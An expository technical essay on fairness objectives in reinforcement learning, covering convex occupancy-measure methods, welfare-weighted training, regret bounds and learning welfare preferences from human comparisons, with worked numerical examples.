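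The general problem is to minimise a cost f(d) over the polytope, where f is convex, or equivalently to maximise a concave welfare function. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study problems of this form. Several concerns about evenness fit it:

- **Equal expected benefits.** Each person's expected return is a linear function of d, so the smallest expected return and the generalised Gini welfare of the returns are both concave in d. So is the logarithm of Nash welfare.
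- **Visits spread evenly over places.** The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of visits that go to s. The truck's entropy is 0 if it stays in East, 0.33 if it crosses on the first night and stays in West, and 0.69 if it splits its days equally.
- **A target distribution.** If East has twice as many people as West, the designer might aim for shares of ⅔ and ⅓ and penalise the squared distance from them.

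Researchers mostly developed the last two for other purposes. Entropy makes an agent explore, and a target distribution makes it imitate an expert.

### A reward that changes after every round

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some convex costs, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the cost, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy and some costs have only randomised ones. The truck's deterministic stationary policies, for example, split the days 10 to 0, 5.26 to 4.74 or 1 to 9, and none of them splits the days 5 to 5.

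Their method still uses ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a reward that changes. It relies on the fact that a convex function is the highest of its tangent planes:

f(d) = max over λ of [ λ·d − f\*(λ) ].

Here λ lists the slopes of a plane, one for each state and action, and f\*(λ) sets the plane's height. Minimising f then becomes a game in which the cost player chooses λ to make the expression large and the policy player chooses d to make it small. Once λ is fixed, the height is constant, so the policy player only has to minimise λ·d, which is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem with reward −λ(s,a).

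We can run the game by hand for an agent that makes one choice, between serving A and serving B. Let d_A and d_B be the probabilities of each, and let the cost be d_A² + d_B², which is lowest at ½ each. The slopes are 2d_A and 2d_B. In each round, the cost player works out the slopes at the average of all the policies so far and uses their negatives as the rewards. The policy player then picks the best action. Suppose it starts with A and settles ties in favour of A:

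| Round | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best response | Average (A, B) | Cost of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none yet | none yet | A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | B | (½, ½) | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | A (tie) | (⅔, ⅓) | 0.556 |
| 4 | −1.33 | −0.67 | B | (½, ½) | 0.5 |

Each best response serves only one person and has a cost of 1. The average is optimal after every even round, and after an odd round K its cost exceeds the optimum by 1/(2K²). The solution is therefore the average. A designer who kept only the last policy, as people usually do after training, would get an agent that serves only A or only B.

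The tie in round 3 also shows why the designer can't fix λ at its best value. At that value, the rewards for A and B are equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to any other.

This version of the game is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising convex functions. In general, the function's value at the average occupancy measure exceeds its minimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For standard choices of players, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

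Real agents can only solve each round approximately, from samples. According to Zahavy and colleagues, getting within ε of the optimum takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³ if the policy player solves every round afresh, and 1/ε² if it makes a single update per round with a suitable algorithm. Halving the error takes eight times as many samples in the first case and four times as many in the second. Both figures assume the cost player is given the visit counts, but in practice it has to estimate them too.

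### What remains of "reward is enough"

The title of Zahavy and colleagues' paper echoes *Reward is enough*, and Satinder Singh is an author of both. But Zahavy and colleagues prove in their first lemma that no fixed reward is enough for these problems. They show that a reward-maximising algorithm is enough if the reward is repeatedly updated according to the agent's own record. For example, serving A earns −2 when the agent has served only A, and −1 when its record is even.

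This resembles the rewards with added memory, which use a running total of what has happened in the present run. The cost player instead uses a record of how often earlier policies would visit each state on average across possible runs, and no single run contains that information.

The designer's goal also remains outside the reward, in f, which only the cost player uses, and in the step that averages the policies. The agent takes each round's rewards as given and doesn't plan for how its choice will change the next round's. So the result supports the claim that agents built to maximise a scalar can serve such goals, but not the reward hypothesis, which says that the goal itself can be expressed as a scalar reward.

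### An even average and an uneven run

The designer still has to turn the average into behaviour. Suppose the truck must minimise the square of its days in East plus the square of its days in West, and it starts by staying in East. Over nine rounds, its best response is to stay in East in four rounds, and to cross at once and stay in West in the other five. The average is exactly 5 days in each village, since the truck spends 4 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 45 days in East over the nine rounds.

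One way to carry this out is to draw one of the nine policies at the start of a run and follow it throughout. Another is to convert the average occupancy measure into a single stationary policy, under which the agent leaves East with probability 1/9 each night and never returns. The table compares these with the policy found earlier. Its last column shows the smaller of the two villages' discounted totals in each run, averaged over runs.

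| Policy | Expected days (East, West) | Average smaller total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw one of the nine policies and keep to it | (5, 5) | 0.56 |
| Leave East with probability 1/9, never return | (5, 5) | 2.69 |
| Always leave East, leave West with probability 8/9 | (5, 5) | more than 4.7 |

The first two are another pair with the same occupancy measure, so no function of it can distinguish them. The third differs from them in its actions but not in its days per village, so this cost can't distinguish it from them either. A designer who optimises the cost might end up with any of the three.

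The main criticism of this approach in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) is that its objective scores an average over infinitely many runs, whereas people deploy a policy for a limited number, sometimes only once. The paper's examples include a trading strategy, a self-driving car and a course of medical treatment.

The argument is again Jensen's inequality. If D is the share of visits that each state receives in the runs that actually happen, then for a concave welfare function W,

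E[ W(D) ] ≤ W( E[D] ).

The right side is what the designer optimises, and the left side is the welfare to expect from the actual runs. (Mutti and colleagues write the inequality for convex costs, where it points the other way.)

They also bound the loss from optimising the wrong side. Over n runs of T steps with S states, the policy that is best on average falls short of the one that is best for n runs by at most

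4LT √( 2S log(4T/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L measures how steeply the objective can change. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound.

The bound can be very loose. For the two-day assistant, if A and B are the states and the score is the smaller share of help, then T = 2, S = 2 and L = ½. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 18/√n. Tossing a fresh coin each day is optimal on average, and its true shortfall is about 0.28/√n for large n. The smaller share cannot exceed ½, so the bound is uninformative until the same two people have gone through about 1,300 rounds.

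Mutti and colleagues therefore add three experiments in tiny environments, comparing the best policy for one run with the best policy on average, over 1,000 runs each:

- In the first, the agent has six steps to spread its visits evenly over three states. The single-run policy remembers where it has been and always succeeds. The other policy randomises in every state, so some of its runs are uneven.
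- In the second, the agent has five steps to choose between safe and risky investments, and the score is its average result in the worst 40 per cent of cases. The single-run policy reacts to how earlier investments turned out and does significantly better.
- In the third, the agent has twelve steps to match an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy matches the expert perfectly, while the other often misses.

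The last policy misses because the number of visits to each state varies by chance. If each step were an independent draw with the expert's odds, only 24 per cent of runs would contain exactly four visits to the first state and eight to the second.

Whether all this is an error depends on what the designer wanted. Mutti and colleagues call the single-run score the actual objective, which assumes the goal is equal results. If the designer wants equal chances, the average is the right thing to score, and the policy with the best average needs no correction. Mutti and colleagues also note that neither objective can express everything the other can, since scoring the average allows more orderings of policies and scoring the runs allows more orderings of runs. A designer who wants every run to be even should go back to a reward with memory, which Mutti and colleagues also use to compute their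 single-run policies.

### One weight per person

When the designer cares about people's expected returns, the cost player can use a much shorter list of numbers, with one weight per person. If the environment is known, a linear programme can find the policy with the highest minimum expected return by maximising v subject to every person's expected return being at least v. Mandal and Gan turn this into a game in which one player sets the weights and the other uses the weighted sum of people's rewards as its reward. The first player shifts weight towards people with lower expected returns.

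Generalised Gini welfare has the same structure, because it is the lowest weighted sum of returns across all ways of assigning its weights to people. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓ and returns of 3 and 6, the two assignments give ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4 and ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 6 = 5, so the welfare is 4.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer used this to train neural networks. At each update, their method estimates everyone's expected return, gives the largest weight to the lowest and adjusts the network to increase the weighted sum. This directly improves the welfare of expected returns. They also adapted DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. They acknowledge that this version optimises only a lower bound on this welfare, because it applies the welfare function to one sampled outcome at a time.

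They tested the methods on a simulated habitat of sea otters and abalone over ten years, a junction of four roads and a computer network with 16 hosts. They repeated the training 50 times in the first two and 20 times in the third. In all three, the agents trained on generalised Gini welfare had higher welfare and a lower coefficient of variation, which means more even returns, than the same algorithms trained on the average. In the first two environments they did worse on the average, as expected.

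Each weight in these experiments was half the one before it. With 16 hosts, the worst-off host has half of the total weight and the best-off about one part in 65,000. The network experiment is therefore close to a test of priority for the worst-off, and provides little evidence about milder forms of the rule.

### How many episodes it takes to learn

Mandal and Gan also measure the price of not knowing the environment. Their agent interacts with it for T episodes of H steps, and its regret is the total welfare it loses compared with the best fair policy. With S states, A actions and n people whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms, are:

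| Welfare function | Regret is at most | Regret can be at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash (product) | n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT) | n (H/2)ⁿ √(SAT) |

In each case the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to 0, but this can take a long time. With 10 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, the bound for the minimum guarantees an average loss of at most 1 unit only after about 8 million episodes.

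Nash welfare looks far worse because its regret grows exponentially with the number of people, though much of that growth comes from the units in which welfare is measured. A product of n returns, each up to H, can be as large as Hⁿ, and dividing the upper bound on regret by Hⁿ leaves nHS√(AT). This rescaled bound is less reassuring when people compete for shares of a single total H, since an even split gives each of them H/n and a product of only (H/n)ⁿ. Relative to that product, the bound is nⁿ times larger, or ten billion times larger for ten people.

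Planning with the generalised Gini rule also takes more computation. Planning takes polynomial time for the minimum and for Nash welfare, but Mandal and Gan's method for the Gini rule has a constraint for each possible ranking of the people, which means about 3.6 million constraints for ten people.

For the minimum, they improve the guarantee by a factor of H by using a weaker objective. They add up each person's expected returns over all episodes and take the smallest total, instead of adding up the smallest expected return of each episode, so an episode that favours A can make up for one that favours B. In the example above, the guarantee then needs about 80,000 episodes instead of 8 million. This improvement is meaningful only if the same people take part in every episode.

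### Many fair policies from one network

A single trained policy suits only one set of weights. Siddique, Li and Cao therefore train one network on many sets of weights, so a user can choose among fair policies after training. One version of their method also tracks what each objective has received so far, and another adds random choices.

They prove that some history-dependent policy achieves at least as much welfare as any stationary one. But Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had already proved that some stationary policy, possibly a randomised one, is optimal for the welfare of expected returns, so a history-dependent policy can at best match it.

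Memory of the totals so far helps the learning algorithm, which otherwise compares only future returns. In Siddique, Li and Cao's example, the first objective already has 10 units and the second has none, and the agent can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). Without the totals, the algorithm ranks (5, 5) higher, although (0, 10) would make the totals equal. But a stationary policy that always chooses (0, 10) in that state reaches the same equal totals without memory.

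In tests on the otters and abalone, a small grid with three resources, and an online shop advertising seven products, the new methods had the highest welfare scores. Siddique, Li and Cao also report hypervolume, which measures how large a range of outcomes a set of policies can match or beat. On the grid, the version with memory and randomness scored 24.4, compared with 17.5 for the method they built on. In the shop, the scores were 10.62 and 10.55, with standard deviations of about 2, so there was no real difference. Hypervolume doesn't measure evenness. On the grid, the highest-scoring version collected the resources less evenly than their other two versions, but had higher welfare because it collected more.

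### Adjusting an agent after training

Siddique and colleagues try to make a trained agent fairer without retraining it, since retraining takes a lot of computation. A second network, the critic, estimates how much welfare each action will lead to, given the state and everyone's totals so far. The agent then multiplies its original probability for each action by e^(λQ), where Q is the critic's estimate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

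Suppose the original agent helps A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the critic scores helping B 1 point higher than helping A. The probability of helping B rises to 0.23 with λ = 1 and to 0.69 with λ = 3. If the original agent never helps B, that probability stays at zero whatever the value of λ.

Siddique and colleagues state equal chances as their goal, but their rewards add up to expected welfare, which is only a lower bound on that goal. The bound is useful because a policy that scores 10 on it scores at least 10 on the goal. But Siddique and colleagues also state that an improvement in the bound equals the improvement in the goal, which is false in general.

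Two policies are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. The first policy gives an even chance of (11, 0) or (0, 11), which scores 5.5 on the stated goal and 3.67 on the bound. The second always gives (5, 5), which scores 5 on both. Switching from the first to the second raises the bound by 1.33 but lowers the stated goal by 0.5.

The experiments show how much evenness the adjustment can buy. In one, an agent harvests four crops that regrow at different rates. These are the results for PPO, a common training algorithm, where a coefficient of variation close to 1 means that nearly everything came from one crop:

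| Agent | Total | Coefficient of variation | Smallest crop | Largest crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the total | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same agent, adjusted | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on generalised Gini | 483 | 0.28 | 52 | 203 |

The adjusted agent harvested more in total but still gathered almost none of the smallest crop. Results were similar in a maze with three resources. The amount of the scarcest resource was 0.03 for the original agent, 0.22 for the adjusted one and 57 for the one trained on generalised Gini welfare, while the totals were all between 280 and 297.

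Training for fairness wasn't reliable either. With A2C, another common algorithm, the agent trained on generalised Gini welfare in the harvest task produced results as uneven as those of the agent trained on the total. In the otter and abalone environment, the adjusted agents produced the most even results. An adjustment seems to work when the original agent already takes the fairer actions sometimes, which may be why it did so little for crops that the agent had learned to ignore.

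### Uncertainty about the objective itself

All these methods assume that the designer has written down the right welfare function. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. The designer specifies a set of possible costs f_ξ, one for each value of a parameter ξ, and the agent minimises the worst of them:

minimise over policies the maximum over ξ of f_ξ(d).

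The algorithm alternates between finding the worst ξ for the current policy and improving the policy against it. If the cost is strongly concave in ξ, a measure of how far the policy is from a stationary point shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. At a stationary point, no small change to the policy helps, but the policy may not be the best overall. A second algorithm handles costs that aren't concave in ξ, at a rate of (log K)/K, under a further assumption that prevents the search from cycling.

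The two experiments check that the algorithms converge, and neither concerns evenness. One fine-tunes a small language model, Pythia-70m, to be helpful within a limit on harm. Its objective is a weighted sum, which is an ordinary reward for any fixed weight. The other is about exploration in a small synthetic environment.

Generalised Gini welfare is a worst case of this kind, in which the unknown is which person each weight belongs to. A designer could also include uncertainty about the weights themselves. For two people, though, moving weight from the better-off to the worse-off never raises the score. If the choice is between weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training against the worse of the two therefore always gives the policy for 0.9 and 0.1.

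## Learning the preference from human comparisons

Designers who are uncertain about the welfare function can train against the worst candidate, or they can ask people to compare outcomes. Few people could name a value for ε or say how much reward a day of help deserves, but most can say which of two outcomes is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers a reward from these choices.

### From choices to a reward

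A person watches two runs, or clips from them, and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each run a score R, and the probability that the person picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = exp(R(X)) / [ exp(R(X)) + exp(R(Y)) ].

Two runs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A run that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 per cent chance. The log odds that X is preferred to Y, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal R(X) − R(Y).

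The score is the sum of a per-step reward over the run, and training adjusts that reward to predict people's choices as well as possible. The loss for each label is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a model that always predicts ½ has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, per label. An ordinary algorithm then trains the agent on the learned reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work assumes this reward is Markov.

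### A taste for taking turns produces a flat reward

Suppose people always prefer the two-day assistant's alternating plans, AB and BA, to the plans that help only one person, AA and BB. A Markov reward's predictions depend only on a = r₁(A) − r₁(B), the advantage of helping A on the first day, and b = r₂(A) − r₂(B), the advantage of helping A on the second.

| Chosen | Rejected | Lead of the chosen plan | Loss |
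| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | AA | −b | ln(1 + eᵇ) |
| BA | BB | b | ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ) |
| AB | BB | a | ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) |
| BA | AA | −a | ln(1 + eᵃ) |

The first two losses add up to ln(2 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ), which is smallest at b = 0. The sum of the last two is smallest at a = 0 for the same reason. The best-fitting reward therefore scores A and B equally on both days. Every predicted probability is ½ and the loss is ln 2 per label, even though the people were unanimous. Adding more labels in the same proportions would not change the best fit or the loss per label.

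Showing the pairs in unequal proportions makes things worse. If the designer shows BA against BB three times as often as AB against AA, the best fit has b = ln 3, and the agent learns to help A on the second day regardless of who got help on the first. This favouritism, which nobody asked for, comes from the designer's choice of pairs.

If the state also includes each person's total, the reward model can fit the comparisons. The reward can then be w for helping, on the second day, the person who missed out on the first, and 0 otherwise. Alternating plans then score w more than plans that help the same person twice. If people always pick the alternating plan, the loss falls towards 0 as w grows. If they pick it only 90 per cent of the time, the best w is ln 9, about 2.2, and the loss is 0.325, the lowest possible with labels that noisy. But the model must let the reward for an action depend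 on the totals. A sum of one term for A's total, one for B's and one for today's action fails exactly as before.

A designer who doesn't know what information about the past the reward should depend on can try to learn that too. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) fits a hidden state that accumulates over the run and affects the reward at each step. The hidden state may encode a preference about order, but it may also encode the viewer's changing mood or biased memory. If viewers forget the early days of a long run, the learned state could also omit them, while explicit totals would still include them.

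A related problem is that labels on short clips mix what people want with what they expect the agent to do. A clip that ends with A one unit ahead may look fine to someone who expects B's turn to come next, but unfair to someone who doesn't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models such judgements as the sum of the rewards in the clip plus a value for the state where it ends. To learn about evenness over a run, the designer should show people the whole run, or at least everyone's totals at the start and end of the clip.

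### Single runs don't reveal attitudes to chance

Even with the right memory, a designer can't learn from choices between runs whether people want equal chances or equal results. If x is the list of totals, a policy's score is E[W(x)] under equal results and W(E[x]) under equal chances. A single run h has only one list, x(h), so the average is also x(h) and both scores equal W(x(h)). Every label therefore has the same probability under both views, and no number of labels can distinguish them.

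Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derived a model from axioms in which one parameter, δ, sets the balance between the two:

score = δ W(E[x]) + (1 − δ) E[W(x)].

Without risk, the two terms are equal and δ drops out. Saito's model then reduces to Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's older model of people's dislike of unequal payoffs.

A designer who learns a score from runs and then maximises its expected value sets δ to 0 without asking anyone what it should be. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that extending riskless social preferences to lotteries by expected utility, as this procedure does, violates ex ante fairness.

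The problem also arises outside fairness. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a ranking of good, mediocre and bad runs doesn't determine whether people prefer a reliably mediocre policy to a gamble between good and bad.

The Bradley-Terry model also estimates the sizes of the gaps between scores, but these needn't match the gambles people would accept. If people choose good over mediocre 73 per cent of the time and mediocre over bad 95 per cent of the time, the scores are 4, 3 and 0. The reliable policy then scores 3, against an average of 2 for the alternative. But the gaps come from percentages that measure how consistently people tell two runs apart.

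Methods that allow for risk don't solve this either. In *RA-PbRL* (2024), the designer chooses a risk measure and applies it to the reward for the whole run, so people's labels still don't determine the attitude to risk. Nor can any such measure express a preference for equal chances. If AA and BB both score 0, a coin toss between them is certain to score 0, so any function of the distribution of scores gives the toss the same value as AA.

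### Showing people policies instead of runs

People therefore have to compare policies, or lotteries that represent them. Most people would learn little from a table of action probabilities, so Shao and colleagues also represent a policy as a few weighted runs. For example, a person might compare a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. With k objectives, their method needs at most k + 1 runs to reproduce the policy's expected total on every objective.

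This summary suits someone who cares about equal chances but can mislead someone who cares about equal results. If the assistant tosses a fresh coin each day, each person expects one unit. The run AB has the same averages, and so does an even lottery between AA and BB. A viewer who wants equal results would approve of AB and reject the lottery, although both represent the same policy.

Shao and colleagues also assume that each user weights the objectives linearly. Their algorithm estimates the value of several policies relative to a benchmark, then solves for the weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. But a user with linear weights can never strictly prefer a lottery between two policies to both of those policies, so the method can't detect a preference for equal chances.

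Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, looked for that kind of preference in a simulated driving task. Fifty people compared five driving policies overall and on criteria such as speed and collision risk. The researchers used these answers to build two mixtures of the policies, which they showed to 41 people, with five recorded runs in each of three road settings. One mixture beat the best single policy with 66 per cent of the votes (p = 0.03), and the other lost to it with 29 per cent.

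This evidence against expected reward is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested two mixtures, so the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.025, which the result just misses. The mixtures also drew a new policy every 18 steps, while most runs lasted 80 steps. Viewers may have liked the blend of styles within a run, which a reward with memory could represent. Randomly choosing one policy at the start of each run and using it throughout would be a cleaner test.

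Showing several runs at once can also make feedback more efficient. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), comparing groups of runs was 17.8 per cent more effective than comparing single pairs. When the comparison is about evenness, the designer should show one run of each kind with its probability, rather than draw runs at random. Four random runs of the single-toss policy all favour the same person one time in eight, which makes the policy look like favouritism. The instructions should also say that only one of the runs will happen, or viewers may add them up and conclude that everyone gets a turn.

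### Which questions to ask

It makes sense to begin with certain outcomes, because they reveal W without any complication from risk. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study the family of weighted power means,

M(u) = (Σ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where u lists people's benefits and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average, and lower values give the welfare functions behind Atkinson's index, with ε = 1 − p (so the limit at p = 0 is Nash welfare).

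One type of question is enough to find a person's p. The person chooses between (2, 2) and (1, x) for different values of x. Someone with p = 1 switches to the uneven list at x = 3, and someone with p = 0 switches at x = 4. Someone with p of −1 or lower never switches, however large x is. If the answers are reliable, seven questions can narrow a switching point between 3 and 4 to a range smaller than 0.01.

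The designer can then check whether the answers fit the assumed family. Someone who chooses (1, 5) over (2, 2) but (20, 20) over (10, 50) isn't using any power mean, because power means are scale invariant. If the choice between two lists depends on how much an unaffected third person has, the answers violate separability and suggest something like the generalised Gini rule.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) uses a more direct method, in which respondents state the social value of an extra unit of life satisfaction for people at seven different levels of it. The fitted formula makes that value proportional to U^(−α), where U is the level. For example, someone who thinks the unit is worth twice as much at level 3 as at level 6 has α = 1.

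*Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions* (Bourdache and Perny, 2019) alternates between asking about the weights of the generalised Gini rule and searching for the best allocation. The process can end well before the weights are known precisely. *RIGA* (2023) describes a rule that stops the questions once the largest possible loss from the current choice, over all weights consistent with the answers, falls below a tolerance.

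Suppose the options are (2, 6) and (3, 4), and the worse-off person's weight is between 0.5 and 1. Choosing (3, 4) could lose up to 0.5, and choosing (2, 6) could lose up to 1. The agent can ask a person whether it would be acceptable to take 1 unit from the worse-off person to give the better-off person 3. If not, the weight is above 0.75 and (3, 4) is certainly best. If so, the weight is below 0.75 and (2, 6) can lose at most 0.25. If a loss of up to 0.3 is tolerable, this one question is enough whatever the answer.

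Next, the designer can use the two-day assistant to find out what kind of objective people's answers require. Three comparisons do most of the work:

- alternation against favouritism, using both AB against AA and BA against BB;
- one toss for both days against favouritism, using both AA and BB;
- one toss for who goes first, followed by alternation, against one toss for both days.

| Alternation beats favouritism | One toss beats favouritism | Alternating after the toss beats one toss for both days | What to build |
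| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | Markov reward |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reward with added memory |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nonlinear occupancy objective |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nonlinear function of the distribution over runs |

Mirror-image pairs make the tests easy to score. Under any Markov reward, AB scores higher than AA by exactly as much as BB scores higher than BA, so if the designer shows both pairs equally often, the alternating plan should win half the time overall. Likewise, under any reward for whole runs, with or without memory, a coin toss between two plans should win half the time overall against those plans.

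If the true share is 80 per cent, about 25 independent answers give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. If it is 60 per cent, the designer needs about 210. All three comparisons together need between 75 and 630 answers. These comparisons can rule out a simpler objective, but a group that passes may still violate independence elsewhere, so the designer should also check whether some preferences stay the same when both options are mixed with a third.

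The prize should be slightly smaller when there is a toss, to exclude people who are indifferent. To estimate δ, the designer can find the certain amount that, if given to each person, a respondent considers as good as a toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2). If W is the smaller of the two people's amounts, Saito's formula gives the toss a score of δ, so a respondent who considers 0.4 each as good as the toss has δ = 0.4.

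Ordinary caution about risk also lowers that figure, so the designer should ask about a shared gamble in which both people get 2 or both get nothing. *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) uses four types of decision to separate this caution from concern for others. Brock and colleagues' games, in which people could give away either money or chances of winning, could also serve as templates.

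### How much data the learning needs

Pardeshi and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to log d when the weights on d people are known, and to d log d when the weights must also be learned. Random mistakes at rate ρ multiply this number by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so an error rate of 25 per cent means four times as many comparisons.

These guarantees assume that pairs arrive at random, and they are very conservative. For two people with equal weights and error-free labels, the bound requires about 1.6 million comparisons to ensure that the learned rule mispredicts at most 10 per cent more pairs than the best rule in the family. A designer who chooses which pairs to ask about can learn the rule from far fewer comparisons.

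Their experiment used data from a food-donation service, including estimates of how much 18 stakeholders valued each possible recipient organisation. The researchers generated the welfare judgements themselves, using p = −1.62, random weights and added noise. Their algorithm predicted new comparisons well when it had enough data, but its estimates of p varied considerably. When p is negative, welfare already depends mostly on the lowest benefits, so changing p alters few comparisons. The experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a known rule, and doesn't reveal which rule the service's staff had in mind.

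### Fair policies from learned rewards

In *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023) combine learning a reward with training a fair agent. Their reward model outputs one number per objective. They sum each objective's numbers over a clip, apply generalised Gini welfare to the totals and use the result as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry model.

This also fixes the flat reward in the two-day example. With weights of 1 and ½, alternation has totals of (1, 1) and scores 1.5, while favouritism has totals of (2, 0) and scores 1. The reward doesn't need to include a running total, because the welfare function is applied to the final totals.

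But Siddique and colleagues train the agent to maximise the welfare of its expected returns. This objective measures equal chances, whereas the labels are based on each clip's actual totals, as equal results requires. A single coin toss between AA and BB therefore scores 1.5 in training, the same as alternation, although either run would score only 1 under the model fitted to the labels. The mismatch can't be detected from the labels, because they compare only individual clips.

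The researchers tested the method on tasks involving sea otters and abalone, a grid with three resources, and a junction of four roads. The resulting agent achieved higher welfare and more even results than one trained on ordinary preference labels, though total waiting times at the junction were slightly longer. All the labels were synthetic and the researchers fixed the Gini weights in advance, so the experiments show that the method can optimise for a known preference for evenness, but not that it can discover one in people.

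A different approach is to learn a separate reward from each person. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model per teacher and produces a set of policies for different linear weightings of the teachers. In four simulated control tasks, this worked better than combining conflicting feedback into one reward. If each teacher judges only their own benefit, a designer could apply a welfare function to the learned rewards instead.

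But those rewards are hard to compare across people. Adding 1 to one teacher's reward at every step doesn't change any prediction about runs of equal length, but it can change who appears to be worst off. Doubling all of a teacher's rewards makes that teacher look more consistent, which needn't mean that they have more at stake. Where a benefit has a natural unit, such as litres of water, it is safer to measure it directly and use the comparisons only to learn W.

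Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two runs are equally good or incomparable, and infer several rewards at once from the answers. In their model, people are more likely to call two runs incomparable when one run is better on some objectives and worse on others. They prove that no model with the properties they require has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

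If the objectives are A's and B's benefits, the model cannot represent a preference for evenness. AB gives A one unit less than AA and B one unit more. These differences cancel, so the model predicts that people will choose AB and AA equally often, and with typical settings it makes "incomparable" the most likely answer. Someone who always prefers AB does not find the two options incomparable. To capture that preference, the designer would have to add evenness as a separate objective.

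### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Instead of asking for comparisons, a designer can watch an expert and infer a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, normally assumes that the expert maximises a Markov reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) proves that if the expert instead maximises a concave function of the occupancy measure, the standard method can exclude the true reward.

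In their example, a captain who knows they make mistakes values port A at 10 and port B at 5, but heads for B because the route to A passes dangerous water. An observer who assumes the captain maximises reward perfectly concludes that A can't be worth more than B, however many voyages they watch.

The solution is to let the reward depend on the visit counts as well as the state and action. A candidate reward is acceptable if no other policy would earn more than the expert's when the counts are fixed at those the expert produced. Çelikok and colleagues show that this is the equilibrium condition of a game with a population so large that no individual can change the overall distribution.

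Many reward functions usually fit the same expert behaviour. If an expert helps A and B half the time each, the reward could penalise uneven visits or be the same whoever the expert helps. Watching the expert in a second environment can help. Suppose a visit to B there does half as much good as a visit to A. An expert who maximises the total will always visit A, one who maximises Nash welfare will divide visits equally, and one who maximises the minimum will visit A a third of the time. A designer can't tell from average visit counts whether the expert tosses a coin once per run to choose whom to help or takes turns within the run, so a designer who suspects that the expert cares about equal results has to look at whole runs.

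### Uneven effects and divided raters

Many papers on fairness in learning from human feedback address disagreement among the people who provide the labels. This is separate from learning how evenly effects should be distributed, because a single person can prefer an even distribution, and people can disagree about writing style even when no one receives more than anyone else.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a reward for each group of raters and maximising the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original language model. If every rater prefers AB to AA, there is only one group, so taking the minimum adds nothing, and a flat reward learned from that group's labels would stay flat. The method does address the distribution of effects if A and B are the groups and each judges only their own benefit. Even then, it maximises the smallest expected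 reward, which means giving A and B equal chances of benefiting.

Disagreement among raters can produce the same flat reward as a shared taste for evenness. Suppose half the raters always want more help for A and the other half want more for B. Raters then prefer AB to AA in half the labels, and the other three pairs split the same way, so a Markov reward again predicts ½ for every pair. The raw labels distinguish the two cases, because raters who share a taste for evenness choose alternation every time, while opposing camps choose it half the time. The designer should therefore record who gave each label and check whether each rater's answers fit a reward before pooling them.

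Pooling raters' choices introduces its own biases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one score to pooled choices ranks options by Borda count, which adds up how many alternatives each rater places below an option. If three raters rank three plans X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, the counts are 6 for X, 7 for Y and 2 for Z. The fitted reward therefore puts Y first, although three of the five raters prefer X to Y.

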